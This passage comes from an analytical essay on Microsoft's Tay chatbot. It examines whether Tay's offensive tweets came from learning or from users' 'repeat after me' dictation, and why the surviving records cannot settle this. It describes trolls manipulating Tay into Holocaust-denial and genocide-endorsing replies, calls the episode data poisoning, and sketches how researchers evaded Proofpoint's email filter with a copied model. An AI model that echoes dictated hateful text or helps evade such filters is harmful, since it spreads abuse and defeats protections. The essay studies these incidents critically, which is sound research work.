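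*The Perfect Tweetstorm* makes a similar distinction about the Holocaust reply. Tay could identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and associate it with other words in its data, but it didn't know what people know about the event or why denying it matters. The essay accepts that the tweets expressed anti-Semitic views but objects to calling Tay a neo-Nazi, because that implies a coherent ideology that Tay never displayed. This seems right, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft, because a Holocaust denial on a public account does the same harm whether or not the program believes it.

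The screenshots also give a misleading picture of how Tay usually answered. As Smerity pointed out, Tay sent so many tweets that users were almost certain to find any insulting replies it could produce. They had good reason to screenshot "i do indeed", but not a dull answer to the same question. Better evidence of a belief would be the same position across differently worded questions, including ones where agreeing with the user meant rejecting genocide. @Baron_von_Derp asked only whether Tay supported it. If asked "Do you oppose genocide?", a program that simply agreed with users could also have answered "i do indeed".

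## What records survive, and how have later accounts told the story?

Most ways of testing these explanations require a full set of Tay's tweets and the messages Tay was answering. Nobody outside Microsoft and Twitter appears to have one. As early as 24 March, the blogger Patrick Durusau asked whether anyone had a complete log.

### Deleted or hidden?

Microsoft removed the offensive tweets first. By 25 March an editor on Wikipedia's talk page for Tay could no longer find any that the press had covered, only one mildly off-colour tweet. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that all the offensive posts were gone, though many were still circulating as screenshots.

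Microsoft probably didn't delete most of the other tweets. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users talked about Tay, puts the account at about 93,000 tweets at the end of April but doesn't explain where the number came from. If it came from the counter on Tay's profile, most of the tweets still existed and Microsoft had hidden them by locking the account. Tay had posted about 100,000 tweets over its two runs, so Microsoft would have deleted roughly 7,000. Some of those may have been spam from the relaunch, so this isn't a count of the offensive tweets.

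In mid-April, Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student at Ohio University, asked the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers for a copy of Tay's tweets and the messages that mentioned it (*TayTweets Dataset?*, 2016). Stuart Shulman, the head of the data company Texifter, searched Twitter's archive for 23 and 24 March. He found about 122,000 tweets from other accounts that mentioned Tay but none from Tay's own account, and supposed that Microsoft had deleted everything. Heinz asked whether his tool could retrieve tweets behind a privacy lock. "Absolutely not," he replied, because it had no access to deleted or private tweets. Heinz concluded that he had found none of Tay's tweets because the account was locked, so his search doesn't show how much Microsoft deleted.

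Another member of the list, Cory Salveson, questioned the lock. He argued that Twitter presumably still had the tweets and was giving Microsoft, or even Tay, the same privacy as any other user. He wondered whether the public should be able to request them directly from Twitter. Nobody in the discussion reported obtaining them.

### The users' side of the conversation

The 122,000 mentions may be more useful than they seemed to Heinz, who wrote that they would cost about $100 and were less valuable to her without Tay's own tweets. Tay could echo a sentence only after a user had sent it, so the mentions should include most of the public "repeat after me" requests and the text that followed them. They should also include @ExcaliburLost's question with its exact time, which would settle the screenshot's time zone. If anyone told Tay earlier that day that the Holocaust "was made up", that message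 should be there too.

The set wouldn't include direct messages or conversations on Kik and GroupMe, and Shulman's tool couldn't recover tweets that users had deleted. Some of the trolls' accounts have also disappeared. In 2017, one person who claimed on Wikipedia's talk page to have taken part said that the Twitter account they had used was later banned. Nobody on the mailing list reported buying the set.

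### Screenshots, snapshots and datasets

Most of the surviving evidence is screenshots. The largest collection Heinz found was an album on the image-sharing site Imgur, which the Australian writer Tully Hansen had sent her. Screenshots can be cropped, and they can also show the wrong account. Heinz warned the list that at least one fake Tay already existed.

Tweets that news sites embedded in their articles are harder to fake. Twitter supplies an embedded tweet's text, account name and date, and the words can stay on the page after the original is gone. Snopes (2016) preserves a harmless example, in which Tay wrote that a "fantastic piece of art smells of inspiration". The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, preserves the Ricky Gervais reply in the same form, including the name of the user Tay was answering. But an embedded tweet doesn't include the whole thread. Google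 kept cached copies like the one Thomas found only temporarily, so readers now depend on his account of the thread.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores saved web pages, has several snapshots of Tay's mobile Twitter page. The link Salveson posted is time-stamped 02:28 UTC on 24 March, or 10:28 PM on 23 March in New York. If the viewer who took the Holocaust screenshot was on Eastern time, that is three minutes after Tay's reply. But Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so a page showing its latest 20 would cover about 12 seconds, and a snapshot is very unlikely to have caught the reply.

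In about 2023, a user called Honkware posted a dataset called *TayAITweets* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. It has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, at most around a tenth of Tay's output. Its description is 28 bytes long, enough for a licence tag and little else, so Honkware doesn't explain there where the tweets came from or who selected them. It is unclear whether the dataset includes either of the two replies or the messages Tay was answering. Even if it includes the Holocaust reply, someone could have copied the text from the well-known screenshot, so it wouldn't be independent confirmation.

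The other dataset, at Birkbeck, University of London, doesn't concern Tay. Raksit (2021), in *Subjection in the human:non-human encounter tweets and code*, collected 122,299 tweets containing "you are a bot" for a master's dissertation in psychoanalytic studies. The total is close to Shulman's figure only by coincidence. Raksit says the tweets date from June 2016 onward, more than two months after Tay went offline, but the catalogue entry gives a starting date of January 2016. If that is right, a few of the tweets might be addressed to Tay, but they would be users' messages, not Tay's replies.

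Archive Team's *Twitter stream data* may be a more useful source, though nobody collected it with Tay in mind. Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves copies of disappearing websites, recorded "Spritzer", a small sample of all Twitter posts. Baylor University's *Archive Team* describes the monthly files, which include all the data fields that Twitter supplied with each tweet, and provides a script for searching them by keyword.

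The Spritzer sample is usually thought to be about 1% of public tweets. If that is right and the files for March 2016 are complete, they should contain roughly 960 of Tay's tweets, including some that Microsoft later deleted. The chance that they include the Holocaust reply is only about 1 in 100. But researchers could match the sampled tweets with the users' messages in Shulman's set and count how many were echoes. The estimate would be rough, because if 1 in 50 of Tay's tweets was offensive, the sample would contain only about 19 offensive ones.

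### Why the saved tweets can't give a percentage

Heinz pointed out that screenshots would contain the most inflammatory tweets and only "a fraction of a fraction" of the total. Screenshots are also a problematic record for the dispute over "repeat after me", because people had different reasons for saving different kinds of tweet. A troll who dictated a slur usually wanted a screenshot from the start. A reporter who knew about the trick might have ignored many echoed tweets and saved one reply that nobody had dictated. Someone Tay insulted might save the insult however it arose. Fortune (2016) reported that Zoe Quinn, a game developer and a target of Gamergate harassment, had posted a screenshot of Tay calling her a "whore".

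Which tweets people saved can greatly affect how much of the abuse appears to be Tay's own. As an invented example, suppose Tay posted 1,000 offensive tweets, of which 900 were echoes of text users had dictated and 100 were undictated replies. If people saved 1 in 20 of the echoes and half of the undictated replies, 45 echoes and 50 undictated replies would survive, and most of the abuse would appear to be Tay's own. If people instead saved half of the echoes and 1 in 20 of the undictated replies, 450 echoes and 5 undictated replies would survive, and dictation would appear to explain almost all of the abuse.

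Nobody knows how likely people were to save each kind of tweet, so the surviving tweets can't be used to calculate what share of Tay's output denied the Holocaust or endorsed genocide. Finding more screenshots wouldn't help if people had saved them for the same reasons.

### Whom did Twitter users blame?

Neff and Nagy instead studied what people said about Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on Tay's behaviour or abilities. The tweets were posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 and used the hashtag #taytweets, #tayandyou or #tay. The researchers read them for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and then compared their interpretations.

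They found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that people had corrupted. One wrote that if the village raising a child is Twitter, the child becomes "a vulgar, racist, junkie troll". Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes a similar split between people who called Tay a mirror of society and people who feared that technology would leave users powerless.

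Neff and Nagy described two views of Tay in the tweets they studied, one that put all the blame on people and one that put it on runaway technology. They don't report how many tweets expressed each view, so we can't tell from their study which was more common. Dissatisfied with both, they proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for the way users and a program act through each other, and argued that Tay's tweets came from several such influences at once.

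The study is good evidence of how people reacted, but commenters on a hashtag had no special knowledge of how Tay worked. Neff and Nagy state that they were not trying to explain how or why Tay became antisocial, yet they write that its "learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly". They don't trace any offensive tweet to something Tay had learned, and in one of their clearest examples Tay simply repeated the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan, at a user's request.

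### How "learned from trolls" became the usual explanation

Later writers have often been more confident that Tay learned from its users than the evidence allows. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) acknowledges the "repeat after me" trick but adds that Tay "internalized" some of what trolls taught it and repeated this unprompted. The article's only example is the Gervais reply. It doesn't identify anyone who had told Tay anything similar, or consider Smerity's suggestion that Tay may not have learned online at all.

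The Verge had listed the same reply as one that no user had dictated. It also wrote that "it seems" some of the bad material was "sinking in", but it didn't offer the reply as proof. IEEE Spectrum presents the reply as something Tay had learned, but gives no new evidence for this.

Know Your Meme also writes that Tay came to "internalize" messages from /pol/ and use them with other people. But it explains some of the tweets differently, saying that Tay's answers became offensive when read alongside messages it couldn't understand. This second explanation doesn't require Tay to have learned anything from users, and it fits the reply "it was made up" rather well.

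Know Your Meme also reports, citing a website called SocialHax, that Microsoft altered Tay's learning during the day, which would mean that Tay had been learning. The evidence for such a change may be very thin. A Wikipedia editor checked a related claim, that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Tay, and found that it appeared to come from a reader's comment under the SocialHax article. The commenter had only observed Tay's behaviour, and the editor removed the claim.

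Computer security writers usually call the episode data poisoning. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, lists it under that name. *Tay Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, says that conversations directly influenced Tay, so users' abusive tweets "eventually led to Tay generating similarly inflammatory content".

In the predecessor to ATLAS, which Hack Liberty hosts, the entry just before Tay's has stronger evidence. It describes an attack on an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, names the two researchers who reported it, and links to a public record of the vulnerability. It also explains how they built a copy of the filter's model, used it to find what the filter would let through, and wrote emails that got past the real one. Nobody outside Microsoft could do the same for Tay without its logs or a description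 of how it learned.

MITRE (2023) has announced that it works with Microsoft on ATLAS. That could make the entry better informed, since somebody at Microsoft may know exactly what happened. But the catalogue isn't fully independent of the company, and the word "poisoning" fits Lee's claim that Tay was the victim of an attack.

The label has spread well beyond security catalogues. Deloitte says the trolls managed to "retrain" Tay, a more specific claim than any Microsoft made publicly. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a textbook chapter, uses Tay to introduce the subject. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, says Tay would "ideally" learn from conversations, which describes Microsoft's aim but leaves open whether Tay did so.

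Reference works don't resolve the disagreement. One encyclopedia article on Tay says both that users taught it inflammatory messages and that many of the tweets came from "repeat after me". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* lists "Twitter users' input" as Tay's data, but that field covers any data a system "used or were trained on". Tay used a message every time it answered one, so the entry would be correct even if Tay had learned nothing from users that day.
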